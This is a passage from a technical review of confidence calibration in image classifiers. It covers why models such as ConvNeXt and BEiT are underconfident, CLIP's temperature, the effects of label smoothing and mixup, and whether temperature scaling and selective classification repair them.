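Unlike most of the older models, the three underconfident models in the study by Hekler and colleagues were pretrained on ImageNet-22k, a larger collection that contains ImageNet's own 1,000 classes. (ImageNet-21k is another name for essentially the same collection.) The table shows how each model was trained.

| Model | Pretraining | Later training | Underconfident on ImageNet |
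|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | none | ImageNet | no |
| Swin-S3-B | none | ImageNet | no |
| ViT-B/16 | ImageNet-21k | ImageNet | no |
| ConvNeXt-B | ImageNet-22k | ImageNet | yes |
| BEiT-B/16 | ImageNet-22k, hidden image parts | ImageNet-22k with labels, then ImageNet | yes |
| EVA-S/14 | ImageNet-22k, hidden image parts | ImageNet | yes |

ViT-B/16 was not underconfident, although it was pretrained on the same kind of data as the three underconfident models, so pretraining on such data is not sufficient to cause underconfidence. Learning to fill in hidden parts of images is not necessary either, since ConvNeXt-B was underconfident without it.

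ViT-B/16 and BEiT-B/16 are the two most similar models in the table. Both are transformers of the same nominal size that cut images into 16-pixel patches, and both finished training on ImageNet. They differ in their pretraining task, in BEiT's additional round of labelled training, and probably in their training recipes. Of the two, only BEiT was underconfident, probably because of one or more of these differences rather than the broad design.

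Hekler and colleagues do not list label smoothing, mixup, CutMix, RandAugment or stochastic depth for any of the six models. This matters most for Swin-S3-B, which was not underconfident. If it was trained with softened labels and heavy augmentation, that would count against an explanation based only on the recipe, because the same methods would have lowered ConvNeXt's confidence but not Swin's. With the torchvision weights, Swin-T, Swin-S and Swin-B were all underconfident, so the Swin design does not itself prevent underconfidence. This weakens the objection but does not remove it.

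Swin-S3-B could also have avoided underconfidence because a heavy recipe cancelled out overconfidence that it would otherwise have had. It was trained on ImageNet alone, so it had more opportunity to memorise its training images than a network with extensive pretraining.

The two versions of ConvNeXt-B do not fit this account well. The version pretrained on ImageNet-22k was more accurate than the torchvision version, at 86.2% against 84.0%, but only about half as underconfident. The torchvision version's lower accuracy suggests that it had less pretraining. If so, pretraining went with higher confidence relative to accuracy in this design, though differences in the training recipe could also explain the result.

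Results from text classifiers count against the idea that large-scale pretraining generally lowers confidence. *Confidence Calibration of Classifiers with Many Classes* also tested two sizes each of T5 and RoBERTa, transformers pretrained on large amounts of text, after fine-tuning them on four classification tasks. All 16 combinations were overconfident, by between 5 and 20 percentage points. RoBERTa-large, for example, sorted questions by topic with an accuracy of 72.8% and a mean confidence of 92.5%. Transformers with extensive pretraining can therefore be markedly overconfident. Text and images differ in many ways, so these results cannot identify the cause of underconfidence in image classifiers.

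### CLIP: confidence from similarity scores

CLIP, which OpenAI released in 2021, is the best-known image model that combines very large-scale pretraining with an unusual way of producing probabilities. It learned from pairs of images and captions and has no fixed list of classes. One part of the network turns an image into a list of numbers, called an embedding, and another part does the same for text. Contrastive training makes the embeddings of matching images and captions more similar and those of mismatched pairs less similar.

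To classify a photograph, a user writes a short description of each class, such as "a photo of a cat". CLIP computes the cosine similarity between the image's embedding and each description's embedding, which measures how closely the two point in the same direction, from −1 to 1. It then divides each similarity by a temperature τ and applies a softmax to convert the results into probabilities.

This temperature has a much larger effect here than in an ordinary classifier, because cosine similarities can only range from −1 to 1. With τ = 1 and 1,000 classes, the highest possible confidence is about 0.7%, which requires a similarity of 1 for the predicted class and −1 for all the others. With ten classes the limit is 45%. In practice the similarities are much closer together. If the right description scores 0.30 and nine others score 0.20, the confidence is 11%, barely above the 10% of a random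 guess. Setting τ to 0.01 raises it to 99.96%.

Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging Domain Expertise and Generalization for Performance Estimation*, plotted the probabilities computed from CLIP's raw similarities on several datasets and found them almost uniform, even for images that CLIP classified correctly. They attribute this to the contrastive objective, which has to balance placing matching pairs close together against spreading all embeddings evenly. An ordinary classifier trained with cross-entropy on one-hot labels tends to produce much more sharply peaked probabilities.

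This kind of underconfidence depends on the choice of τ, so CLIP's calibration in normal use is a separate question. The CLIP results in *Confidence Calibration of Classifiers with Many Classes* must include a suitable scale, because raw similarities could not produce a mean confidence of 83% on ten classes. The table gives accuracy, mean confidence and the gap between them for three sizes of CLIP.

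| CLIP version | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/32 | 88.2 / 83.4 (−4.8) | 62.3 / 52.8 (−9.5) | 57.3 / 57.3 (0.0) |
| ViT-B/16 | 90.2 / 84.8 (−5.4) | 66.7 / 56.0 (−10.7) | 62.9 / 62.6 (−0.3) |
| ViT-L/14 | 95.3 / 90.4 (−4.9) | 76.0 / 65.0 (−11.0) | 70.1 / 72.1 (+2.0) |

Each version of CLIP has the same weights in all three columns, yet it was underconfident on both CIFAR datasets and close to calibrated or slightly overconfident on ImageNet. The gap between confidence and accuracy depended far more on the dataset than on network size. Minderer and colleagues had also found CLIP well calibrated on ImageNet for a model of its accuracy.

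A possible reason is that CLIP uses a single scale for every task. Suppose the best description leads all the others by 0.03 and τ is 0.01. The confidence is then 69% with ten classes, 17% with 100 and 2% with 1,000. Whether those figures are too low or too high depends on how often a description with a lead of 0.03 is correct, which will vary with the images and the wording of the descriptions. CLIP did not train on any of these class lists, so its training did not match its confidence to its accuracy on them.

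CLIP never trained on CIFAR labels, so label smoothing of the CIFAR classes cannot explain its underconfidence on CIFAR. This underconfidence disappears on ImageNet, so it does not show that large-scale pretraining lowers confidence. *Confidence Calibration of Classifiers with Many Classes* suggests that CLIP's combination of images and text, its lack of task-specific training and its very large dataset may each contribute to its unusual calibration.

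Li and colleagues found that a temperature chosen for one dataset often fails on a shifted one. They therefore fit the temperature separately to each set of unlabelled test images, so that CLIP's probabilities are as close as possible to those of an ordinary classifier trained for the task. That classifier may itself be too confident, as they acknowledge, but its probabilities are a better guide than nearly uniform ones.

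### What happened on medical images

Hekler and colleagues also compared architectures on data that differ greatly from ImageNet. They took ResNet, ViT, ConvNeXt and BEiT with weights pretrained on ImageNet and retrained them on four medical tasks:

| Task | Images | Classes |
|---|---|---|
| Breast ultrasound | 780 | 2 |
| Chest X-rays of children | 5,586 | 2 |
| Skin lesions | 10,015 | 7 |
| Retinal scans | 109,309 | 4 |

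The researchers gave each network a new final layer. They first trained only that layer, then the whole network, with smaller steps for the early layers. They chose the number of passes through the data, the learning rates and one design detail by comparing accuracy on parts of the training set.

The two convolutional designs, ResNet and ConvNeXt, were both more accurate and better calibrated than the two transformers on every task. This reverses the ranking that led Minderer and colleagues to suspect that convolutions harm calibration, so the effect of architecture on calibration depends on the data. Hekler and colleagues attribute the convolutional networks' advantage to features that suit medical images, including their focus on local detail and their ability to combine patterns at several scales.

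This is in some ways a better test of architecture than the ImageNet comparison, because all four designs were retrained with the same procedure on the same images. However, they still started from different pretrained weights. The results are also ECE values, which do not measure whether the transformers were overconfident or underconfident.

Retraining also removed the unusual fall in ECE that ConvNeXt and BEiT had shown on damaged photographs. When Hekler and colleagues applied 15 kinds of damage, at five levels each, to the skin images, ECE rose with the error rate for all four designs, as it had for older models on ImageNet. BEiT's ECE increased least, and ConvNeXt had the lowest ECE overall.

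They attribute the behaviour on ImageNet to training, particularly extensive pretraining on similar images. The result shows that the architecture does not always produce this behaviour. But the medical networks also started from pretrained weights and still lost the behaviour, so pretraining could be responsible only if its benefit depends on the pretraining images resembling the test images.

Fine-tuning is another plausible explanation, because the final-layer weights set the scale of the logits and that layer was new in the medical experiments. A network's confidence could therefore depend more on fine-tuning than on pretraining. The same reasoning applies to ImageNet classifiers pretrained on a larger dataset, so their fine-tuning recipe is the most important missing information.

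### How far label smoothing explains ConvNeXt

By the smoothing formula, ε = 0.1 would make an otherwise calibrated network of ConvNeXt's accuracy underconfident by 8.6 points, close to the ECE of 9.4 points that Hekler and colleagues measured. But mixup with α = 0.2 softens labels by the same amount on average, so it would produce the same gap if that softening carried over fully to ordinary photographs. The gap could also come from several partial effects, or from heavy softening partly offset by overconfidence.

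The torchvision networks provide a wider test of whether smoothing of 0.1 generally explains the gap:

| Network | Measured gap | Gap predicted by smoothing of 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| ViT-L/16 | −0.8 | −8.0 |
| Swin-B | −3.9 | −8.4 |
| Swin-T | −6.8 | −8.1 |
| EfficientNetV2-L | −8.5 | −8.6 |
| ConvNeXt-B | −18.7 | −8.4 |
| EfficientNetV2-M | −24.9 | −8.5 |
| ResNet-50 | −41.1 | −8.1 |

Only four of the 23 networks have a gap within two points of the prediction. ConvNeXt-B matches the prediction closely with its timm weights, but with its torchvision weights it is underconfident by more than twice the predicted amount. Smoothing of 0.1 cannot fully explain the torchvision result, and the timm match may be partly due to chance.

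ResNet-50 is the most extreme case. Suppose its recipe combined smoothing of 0.1 with mixup or CutMix at α = 1, and all of that softening carried over to ordinary photographs. The larger share of a blend averages 0.75, so a prediction that is certain to be right would have a confidence of about 0.75 × 0.9 = 0.675. Multiplying this by the accuracy of 80.8% gives a mean confidence of about 55%, but the measured value is 39.7%. Other parts of the recipe must account for the remaining 15 points or so, or the methods must reinforce one another in ways these simple formulas miss.

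### Training with a separate yes-or-no question for each class

Another difference between recipes is the loss. Some recipes replace the usual softmax cross-entropy with binary cross-entropy, which treats each class as its own yes-or-no question. It converts each logit into a separate probability s_k and adds up the losses:

$$s_k = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-z_k}}, \qquad L = -\sum_k \left[t_k \log s_k + (1 - t_k)\log(1 - s_k)\right]$$

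Here t_k is the target for class k. The probabilities s_k need not sum to one, and the average loss for each class is lowest when s_k equals the average target for that class. Most calibration studies, however, measure confidence with a softmax over the same logits.

The softmax exponentiates each logit, which here gives the odds s_k/(1 − s_k). Its confidence is therefore the odds of the predicted class divided by the total odds of all classes. For the blurry photographs of which 70% show a wolf and 30% a dog, the odds are 0.7/0.3 = 2.33 for wolf and 0.3/0.7 = 0.43 for dog, so the softmax gives wolf a probability of 2.33/2.76 = 0.84. A network that fits its binary loss perfectly is overconfident by 14 points on these photographs when its logits go through a softmax.

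Label smoothing also lowers confidence less with binary cross-entropy than with softmax cross-entropy. With smoothing of 0.1 on ImageNet and an image whose class is certain, a model that fits the smoothed targets perfectly has a confidence of 0.90 if trained with softmax cross-entropy, and 0.989 if trained with binary cross-entropy and a softmax is applied to its logits.

The opposite error arises if the network leaves the wrong classes slightly too likely. If it gives each of the 999 wrong classes a probability of 0.002 instead of the target of 0.0001, their odds add up to about 2, and the softmax confidence falls by 17 percentage points to 9.0/(9.0 + 2.0) = 0.82. Weight decay or stopping training early could leave such errors.

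The effect of binary cross-entropy on confidence depends on how closely the network fits its targets, and we cannot predict from theory alone whether it will raise or lower confidence. When two training recipes use different losses, we cannot attribute a difference in confidence to label smoothing or mixup without also accounting for the loss.

### An experiment that could separate the causes

A factorial experiment, which trains a network for every combination of settings, could separate the suspected causes. A reasonable version for ImageNet has six factors with two settings each:

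| Factor | Setting 1 | Setting 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Architecture | ConvNeXt-B | ViT-B/16 |
| Pretraining | none | ImageNet-21k |
| Label smoothing | 0 | 0.1 |
| Image mixing | none | mixup and CutMix |
| Other augmentation | crops and flips | RandAugment and erasing |
| Loss | softmax cross-entropy | binary cross-entropy |

Testing all combinations requires 2⁶ = 64 networks, or 192 with three random starts each. A well-chosen half of the combinations, 32 networks, is enough to estimate the effect of each factor and each pair of factors, provided that interactions among four or more factors are negligible. Weight decay, stochastic depth and training length would have to stay fixed or become factors, and each new factor doubles the size of the full experiment.

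The main result for each network should be its confidence gap, reported with its accuracy and best temperature. With 25,000 test photographs, the sampling error in the gap is only about a quarter of a point, so differences between random starts would probably add more noise. Measuring accuracy and confidence on the augmented training images would also show whether a network is underconfident on the test photographs because it remained uncertain about its training images.

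The competing explanations predict different results. If the recipe is responsible, adding smoothing or image mixing should lower confidence by similar amounts in ConvNeXt and ViT, with or without pretraining. If architecture is responsible, the two should differ even when they share a recipe. If pretraining is responsible, the gap should change when the larger dataset is added and nothing else changes.

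A smaller experiment could test the last stage of training alone by taking published weights pretrained on ImageNet-21k for several architectures and fine-tuning each on ImageNet with and without label smoothing, and with and without image mixing. Four architectures would require 16 short training runs. If these choices moved the confidence gap by several points, the final stage would matter regardless of how the network was pretrained. Traces of the pretraining recipe would remain, but they would be the same in all four versions of each network.

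The effects in either experiment probably would not simply add up. An invented example shows the difficulty. Suppose that the confidence gap, in points, is as follows:

| | No mixup | Mixup |
|---|---|---|
| No label smoothing | +6 | −5 |
| Label smoothing | −3 | −9 |

Smoothing alone lowers the gap by 9 points and mixup alone by 11. If the effects added up, both together would lower it by 20, from +6 to −14, but here they reach only −9. The interaction is the difference between the two:

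$$\text{interaction} = g_{\text{both}} - g_{\text{smoothing}} - g_{\text{mixup}} + g_{\text{neither}} = -9 + 3 + 5 + 6 = +5$$

This could happen because mixup leaves less overconfidence for smoothing to remove. Smoothing lowers the gap by 9 points if it is added first and by only 4 if mixup is already in use. The share of the underconfidence due to smoothing then depends on the rest of the recipe.

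Matched experiments show that architecture can change the effect of the training recipe. In experiments by Nauen and colleagues on 200 ImageNet classes, mixup quadrupled the ECE of a ResNet-50 but nearly halved that of the transformer DeiT-S, which was much worse calibrated than the ResNet-50 when neither used mixup.

This is also why the settings in the factorial table would need care. A vision transformer without pretraining, image mixing or strong augmentation tends to memorise its training set, so it may be inaccurate and very overconfident. Averaging its results with the others would exaggerate how much the recipe lowers the confidence of a transformer people would actually use. The experiment should report each method's effect separately for networks with and without pretraining, and compare networks of similar accuracy where possible.

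## Whether one temperature undoes the effect

If underconfidence is only a wrong scale, its cause matters little in practice, because anyone with a few thousand labelled images can fit a temperature and remove it. But if the methods that lower confidence also blur the difference between safe and doubtful predictions, no temperature can repair the damage. Researchers disagree about which is true of modern networks, partly because they measure different things. Three faults can make a network's confidence wrong:

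| Fault | Example | Repair |
|---|---|---|
| Scale | Every logit is 30% too small | One temperature |
| Shape | Confidence is 4 points low on hard images and 10 points low on easy ones, as in a perfect fit to smoothed labels | A curve that maps each confidence to a corrected one |
| Order | Right and wrong answers have similar confidence | None that uses the confidence alone |

ECE does not measure how well confidence separates correct predictions from wrong ones. Suppose two networks each classify 800 of 1,000 scans correctly. Network A gives 700 scans a confidence of 0.95 and gets 665 of them right, and gives the other 300 a confidence of 0.45 and gets 135 right. Network B gives every scan a confidence of 0.80. Both have an ECE of zero, but only A's confidence helps a hospital decide which scans a doctor should check.

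### How much one number repairs

Hekler and colleagues fitted a temperature for each of their ImageNet classifiers on 5,000 held-out photographs. ConvNeXt's ECE fell from 0.094 to 0.016 and ViT's from 0.038 to 0.021, so ConvNeXt became the better calibrated of the two. Scaling with a single temperature removed about five sixths of ConvNeXt's ECE, and the remaining 0.016 is not far above what chance alone adds to an ECE.

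The study also tested two more flexible corrections, isotonic regression (a rising step curve from old confidence to new) and splines (a smooth curve). Both beat temperature scaling on every ImageNet model, which suggests that a single temperature left a small error in the shape of the confidence curve. Temperature scaling had almost no effect on Swin's calibration. On three of the four medical tasks, recalibration helped less than on ImageNet, and temperature scaling was more reliable there than isotonic regression or splines.

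These results support the view that ConvNeXt's underconfidence is mostly a matter of scale. They do not test the order of its predictions.

### Smoothing and focal loss after rescaling

The opposing view rests largely on Wang, Feng and Zhang (2021), *Rethinking Calibration of Deep Neural Networks*. They trained small networks on three image datasets and on 20 Newsgroups, a set of online discussion group messages on 20 topics. Some networks were trained with ordinary one-hot labels, and others with label smoothing, focal loss or a penalty on the size of the logits. For each of these last three methods, they picked the strength that gave the lowest ECE on the test data, which favours these methods before rescaling. They then fitted temperatures on held-out data. The table gives the ECE in percent before and after, with the temperature in brackets.

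| Dataset | One-hot labels | Label smoothing | Logit penalty | Focal loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| House numbers | 3.03 → 0.72 (1.82) | 1.84 → 1.35 (1.11) | 1.85 → 1.22 (1.12) | 1.01 → 0.80 (1.10) |
| CIFAR-10 | 6.43 → 0.95 (2.51) | 2.72 → 2.54 (0.96) | 2.93 → 2.71 (0.95) | 3.00 → 1.39 (0.76) |
| CIFAR-100 | 19.53 → 1.35 (2.19) | 2.27 → 1.37 (1.04) | 8.07 → 3.92 (1.24) | 2.34 → 2.14 (0.97) |
| 20 Newsgroups | 20.82 → 3.11 (4.18) | 5.85 → 5.22 (1.06) | 13.31 → 2.71 (1.48) | 3.82 → 3.77 (0.89) |

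The ordinary networks had the worst calibration on every dataset before rescaling. After rescaling, they were best on house numbers and CIFAR-10, level with label smoothing on CIFAR-100, and second to the logit penalty on 20 Newsgroups. Most of the other networks had best temperatures close to 1, so their average confidence was already about right and rescaling could remove little error. The remaining error on CIFAR-10 was overconfidence on low-confidence images, which a single temperature cannot correct without affecting the other images.

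Much of that error seems to come from the shape of the mismatch between confidence and accuracy, which one temperature can't correct. Wang and his co-authors also tried histogram binning, which replaces each confidence with the accuracy that similar predictions had on held-out data. It brought the smoothed network's ECE on CIFAR-10 to 0.94%, against 0.74% for the ordinary network. However, binning would also give network B in the example a low ECE, so this result doesn't show that smoothing preserved the order of the confidences.

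They argue that the order does suffer, because these methods discard information about which images are hard. To test this, they recorded the point in training after which the network always classified each training image correctly, and treated images learned late as hard. With one-hot labels, the top logits covered a wide range that partly separated easy images from hard ones. With smoothing or the logit penalty, the logits bunched together and the groups overlapped. They also computed the ECE at the best possible temperature throughout training. With label smoothing, this ECE started to rise partway through, and stronger smoothing made it rise earlier and further. They conjecture that the network begins to fit hard images late in training, while smoothing holds down its confidence on easy ones, until the two are difficult to tell apart.

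If penalising confidence does harm, rewarding it might help. An "inverse" focal loss does this by multiplying the cross-entropy by (1 + q)^γ, where q is the probability of the labelled class, which gives extra weight to images the network already finds easy. Networks trained with it were more overconfident than ordinary networks, but after rescaling they had lower ECE on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. On 20 Newsgroups, ordinary focal loss with γ = 1 did best, so no one loss was best on every dataset.

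### Mixup after rescaling

The same lead author and colleagues repeated the comparison for mixup in *On the Pitfall of Mixup for Uncertainty Calibration* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2023), training ResNets of four depths on four datasets with α at 0.1, 0.5 and 1. The table gives the ECE of a ResNet-50 in percent, before and after temperature scaling.

| Dataset | No mixup | α = 0.1 | α = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
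| House numbers | 2.67 → 0.87 | 1.89 → 1.03 | 13.7 → 1.18 |
| CIFAR-10 | 3.99 → 0.79 | 2.22 → 1.07 | 11.5 → 0.91 |
| CIFAR-100 | 12.5 → 2.41 | 6.63 → 1.87 | 7.44 → 2.66 |
| Tiny-ImageNet | 20.5 → 1.23 | 7.51 → 1.28 | 7.44 → 1.65 |

Before rescaling, mixup had a lower ECE than ordinary training in nearly 60% of the comparisons, but after rescaling it had a higher ECE in 39 of 48. The main exception was mild mixup on CIFAR-100, which had a lower ECE than ordinary training at all four depths.

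On house-number images, strong mixup left a calibration error of 13.7%, and one temperature reduced it to 1.18%, only 0.3 points more than without mixup. Nearly all of the harm mixup did to calibration was therefore in the scale of the logits, which one temperature can correct, but a small, fairly consistent part remained.

They trained four variants that each keep only part of mixup, to find the source of the remainder. The table gives the average change in rescaled ECE, in percentage points, compared with training without mixup.

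| Variant | House numbers | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | Tiny-ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shrunken images and labels, no noise | +0.55 | +0.91 | +2.24 | +1.26 |
| Blended labels, ordinary images | +0.55 | +0.78 | +1.56 | +1.14 |
| Blends within one class, one-hot labels | −0.21 | −0.11 | −0.69 | +0.13 |
| Blended images, one-hot labels | −0.16 | −0.21 | −0.53 | +0.27 |

The two variants with soft labels were worse on every dataset, and the two with one-hot labels were mostly better. Soft labels therefore seem to cause most of the underconfidence, as well as the error that remains after rescaling. But the one-hot variants lost most of mixup's gain in accuracy. On CIFAR-100, ordinary mixup with α = 1 raised accuracy by 3.6 points, while blending only the images raised it by 0.2.

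Their remedy, mixup inference in training, keeps the blends but trains on one-hot labels. It blends the same two images twice, for example 80/20 and 20/80, to get logits f₁ and f₂. If logits change in proportion to the blend, the first image alone would have logits (4f₁ − f₂)/3, and the network trains on these logits with that image's real label. The most accurate version raised CIFAR-100 accuracy by 3.4 points and lowered the rescaled ECE by 0.5 points compared with no mixup.

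### Telling right answers from wrong ones

ECE cannot settle whether training has damaged the order, but selective classification can. In this setting a system accepts a prediction if its confidence is above a threshold and otherwise rejects it, perhaps by passing the image to a person. Two numbers describe the result:

$$\text{coverage} = \frac{\text{accepted predictions}}{\text{all predictions}}, \qquad \text{risk} = \frac{\text{wrong accepted predictions}}{\text{accepted predictions}}$$

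Raising the threshold lowers coverage, and it lowers risk if wrong answers tend to have lower confidence. In the earlier example, accepting the 700 most confident predictions gives network A a risk of 5%, while network B's risk stays at 20% whichever 700 it accepts.

Xia, Laurent and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Understanding Why Label Smoothing Degrades Selective Classification*, trained a ResNet-50 and a small vision transformer on ImageNet, changing only the strength of smoothing. They augmented the images only by cropping and flipping, because mixup and CutMix also alter the labels. Smoothing slightly reduced the error when the system accepted every prediction, but increased it as coverage, the share of predictions accepted, fell. When the error rate among accepted predictions was limited to 1%, the smoothed networks could accept almost nothing.

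They then added 50,889 sketches of the ImageNet classes to the test photographs to see how the networks ranked images they had not learned well. The table gives the percentage of wrong answers among the most confident 10% of all predictions.

| Smoothing | Photographs | Sketches | Both together |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.2 | 6.4 | 1.8 |
| 0.1 | 2.3 | 17.8 | 5.2 |
| 0.2 | 3.3 | 24.1 | 8.5 |
| 0.3 | 3.8 | 27.4 | 10.0 |

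Smoothing lowers confidence on average, yet it nearly tripled the errors among the predictions that a cautious system would accept. This is puzzling at first, because a network that fits its smoothed labels perfectly keeps its predictions in the right order. The explanation that Xia and colleagues offer starts from the gradient, which determines how training moves each logit. Let p_k be the true probability of class k and q_k the network's probability. The gradients for ordinary and smoothed labels are

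$$\frac{\partial L_{\text{one-hot}}}{\partial z_k} = q_k - p_k, \qquad \frac{\partial L_{\text{smoothed}}}{\partial z_k} = q_k - (1-\varepsilon)p_k - \frac{\varepsilon}{K}$$

Subtracting one from the other leaves the extra push that smoothing adds:

$$\varepsilon\,p_k - \frac{\varepsilon}{K}$$

A positive value pushes the logit down. The ε/K part is the same for every class, so it doesn't change the softmax output. For the predicted class, p_k is the chance that the prediction is right, so smoothing pushes the top logit down most when the network is most likely to be correct.

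Suppose a network has a confidence of 0.9 on each of two images, with ε = 0.1, but has a 98% chance of being right about one and a 50% chance about the other. The extra downward push is 0.098 for the good prediction and 0.050 for the doubtful one, so the good prediction loses more confidence and the doubtful one moves up the ranking. A network that could fit both images would still rank them correctly, because the ordinary gradient pushes the doubtful logit down by a further 0.4. The explanation therefore applies to images that the network fits badly, which agrees with the large effect on sketches.

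If this account is right, among predictions with the same confidence, a smoothed network's wrong answers should have higher top logits than its right ones. This was true on test images, whereas in the ordinary network the two groups had about equal top logits.

This difference also makes a repair possible. Logit normalisation, a method from earlier work, scores each prediction by its largest logit divided by the overall size of the logits:

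$$\text{score} = \frac{\max_k z_k}{\left(\sum_k |z_k|^r\right)^{1/r}}$$

The user chooses the exponent r on held-out images. The method first subtracts the average logit, which was already near zero in these networks. Suppose the two largest logits are 4 and 2 for one image and 6 and 4 for another, and the rest are too small to matter. Softmax gives both images a confidence of 0.88, but with r = 2 their scores are 0.89 and 0.83. The image with the higher top logit gets the lower score, and a network trained with label smoothing is more likely to misclassify that image.

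Normalising the logits recovered most of the selective classification performance lost to label smoothing, but did little for networks trained without smoothing. Smoothing had therefore kept the information about which predictions were doubtful, but moved it from the softmax confidence to the size of the logits, where a temperature cannot recover it.

Xia and colleagues also point out that smoothing is so common on ImageNet that papers often don't mention it, and that many accurate public models with poor rankings were trained with it. Mixup may have a similar effect, but they did not test it.

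Zhu, Cheng and colleagues (2023) tested mixup in *Rethinking Confidence Calibration for Failure Prediction*. They measured AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. For a ResNet-110 on CIFAR-10, it fell from 90.8% with ordinary training to 86.9% with mixup and 81.9% with label smoothing, although mixup cut the ECE from 4.14% to 2.97%. The ranking was the same for three other network designs on CIFAR-10, and a ResNet-18 on ImageNet also showed harm.

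Temperature scaling made detection slightly worse when the temperature T was fitted on held-out images, and barely improved it even when T was fitted on the test images. This is expected because, with two classes, dividing the logits by T never changes which of two images has the higher confidence, and with more classes it changes the order only a little.

Mixup did less harm on CIFAR-100, where its higher accuracy could outweigh that harm. Zhu and colleagues also report the risk averaged over all levels of coverage, which mixup lowered for three of the four designs on CIFAR-100. A user who cares only about the error rate among accepted predictions may therefore still prefer a network trained with mixup.

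### When classes overlap

Chidambaram and Ge's *On the Limitations of Temperature Scaling for Distributions with Overlaps* (2023) reaches the opposite conclusion about mixup. It studies data in which some images could belong to either of two classes. A network that has memorised its training set assigns a probability near 1 to the label of every training image, and the paper assumes that the network's logits change little near those images. Where the classes overlap, the network therefore assigns a probability near 1 to whichever label the closest training image happened to have.

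A temperature can lower that certainty, but it spreads the probability evenly over all the wrong classes. For example, a photograph may be equally likely to show a wolf or a dog, while a network with 1,000 classes gives "wolf" a high logit and every other class the same low one. The best temperature gives "wolf" a probability of 0.5 and "dog" only 0.0005. The average cross-entropy is then 4.15, compared with 0.69 for the correct prediction of 0.5 for each animal.

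Their theorem generalises this. Even a temperature chosen with knowledge of the true probabilities leaves an error that grows with the logarithm of the number of classes, as the error of random guessing does. A version of mixup that blends several nearby images keeps the error below a fixed limit, however much the classes overlap, because training on blends of wolves and dogs teaches the network to give probability to both.

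The experiments are less convincing than the theorem. The table gives the cross-entropy of a ResNeXt-50, a convolutional network, on CIFAR-10 after Chidambaram and Ge swapped some training labels between pairs of classes.

| Swapped labels | Ordinary training, rescaled | Mixup, not rescaled |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 2.01 | 0.82 |
| 25% | 3.21 | 1.31 |
| 50% | 5.95 | 1.77 |

A very high temperature makes all ten classes equally likely, which gives a cross-entropy of 2.30. A well-fitted temperature should rarely do worse than that, so the losses of 3.21 and 5.95 suggest the fitting procedure stopped far from the best value. These figures probably exaggerate how badly temperature scaling fails.

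On artificial data with two classes and little overlap, the rescaled ordinary network had an ECE of 0.04, against 0.12 for mixup. Mixup did better only when the classes overlapped heavily. That may be why the two studies led by Wang, which used standard benchmarks without added label noise, mostly favoured ordinary training. Blending more than three images also made the networks underconfident on the image datasets.

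### Correcting confidence before the data change

A temperature fitted on clean photographs can also worsen a network's calibration when the images change. It raised EVA's ECE by 0.018 and 0.034 at the two most severe levels of damage. Hekler and colleagues found that more flexible corrections were also worse than none at those levels, though all the corrections helped the newer models at the two mildest levels. For ConvNeXt, recalibration helped on ImageNet-V2 and hurt on ImageNet-A. Simple temperatures deteriorated less than the flexible curves as the damage grew, and for ViT they were better at the fifth level, probably because a curve fitted closely to clean images can be wrong in more ways on damaged ones.

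In the satellite networks tested by Lehmann and colleagues, rescaling with a temperature barely changed the average ECE under moderate cloud (0.403 with it, 0.400 without) and made it worse from the fourth level. Cross-entropy still improved at every level, so whether rescaling helped depended on the measure. Replacing the final layer with a Gaussian process, which tends to be less certain about unfamiliar inputs, roughly halved the overconfidence under heavy cloud.

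*When Should We Trust Medical Image Models?* (2026) tested chest X-ray classifiers on images from a different hospital system. On the original data the best temperatures were between 0.75 and 0.82, so the networks were underconfident. On the new images, those temperatures had mixed effects on ECE and raised the confidence of wrong predictions in all four cases. Wrong predictions would have become more confident even without the change of hospital, because each condition has a yes-or-no answer and a temperature below 1 moves every probability away from 0.5. At T = 0.75, a probability of 0.80 becomes 0.86 whether the answer is right or wrong.

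*Quantile Adaptive Temperature Scaling for Confidence Calibration* (2026) sets each image's temperature by where its confidence ranks among the others, instead of using one temperature for every prediction. That rank stays the same if a shift moves all confidences up or down but preserves their order. The method would not help a network whose confidence ranking is poor.

Mild underconfidence is worth keeping when the data are likely to shift and no labels from the new setting are available. By the arithmetic for shifted images, the uncorrected network is better calibrated once the shift pushes it towards overconfidence by more than half its original gap, which is about 5 points for ConvNeXt. If labelled images from the new setting are available, fitting a temperature on them is better than relying on the shift to cancel the underconfidence.

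Hekler and colleagues suggest that cautious predictions may suit medicine, but caution is a drawback when a system uses a fixed confidence threshold. Suppose a wrong diagnosis is 20 times as bad as having a doctor review the scan. The system should then accept a prediction only if its chance of being wrong is below 1 in 20, which means a confidence above 0.95. A network that perfectly fits labels smoothed by 0.1 never exceeds 0.90, so a doctor would have to review every scan. A network with low average confidence can also rank its predictions poorly, as the errors on sketches show.

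### What confidence should match

All these corrections treat the label as the truth. People disagree about the label for many images, but datasets usually record only the majority vote. *Confidence Calibration under Ambiguous Ground Truth* demonstrates the consequence with three groups of artificial points. In one group, 70% of annotators choose one class and 30% another, but every point gets the majority label. The network looked underconfident when measured against majority labels, and a temperature of 0.62 cut that ECE from 3.25% to 1.11%. The same temperature raised the ECE against individual annotators' labels from 6.26% to 9.64%.

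Every point in the ambiguous group has the same majority label, so the cross-entropy on those points keeps falling as confidence in that label approaches 1, although only 70% of annotators chose it. A temperature fitted on majority labels therefore tends to be too low to match the annotators' level of agreement.

The same result holds for real photographs in CIFAR-10H, which has about 51 human labels for each CIFAR-10 test image. For a ResNet-50, the best temperature was 2.03 on majority labels and 3.18 on the full set of human labels. The ECE against individual annotators was 4.29% with the lower temperature and 1.51% with the higher one. The larger error came from replacing varied human labels with their majority. Using one randomly chosen human label per image gave an ECE of 1.53%, almost as low as using all of them.

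In *Temperature Scaling Is Not Enough*, Dogah (2026) found that the temperature fitted to human label distributions was higher than the usual one in all nine of his set-ups. For three ResNets on CIFAR-10H, it was about 1.3 times as high, and using the usual temperature made little difference to the squared error. For language models judging whether one sentence follows from another, it was 2.2 to 3.5 times as high, and the loss from using the usual temperature was much larger. Half of the language set-ups had an accuracy of only 50% to 53% on three classes, so their exact figures mean less.

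The ImageNet measurements use one label per photograph, which complicates the claim that modern image classifiers are underconfident. Some of ConvNeXt's apparent underconfidence could fairly reflect photographs that people would label differently. Label smoothing is unlikely to reproduce this disagreement, because it gives the same extra probability to every wrong class, whereas people who are unsure about a wolf usually hesitate between a wolf and a dog.

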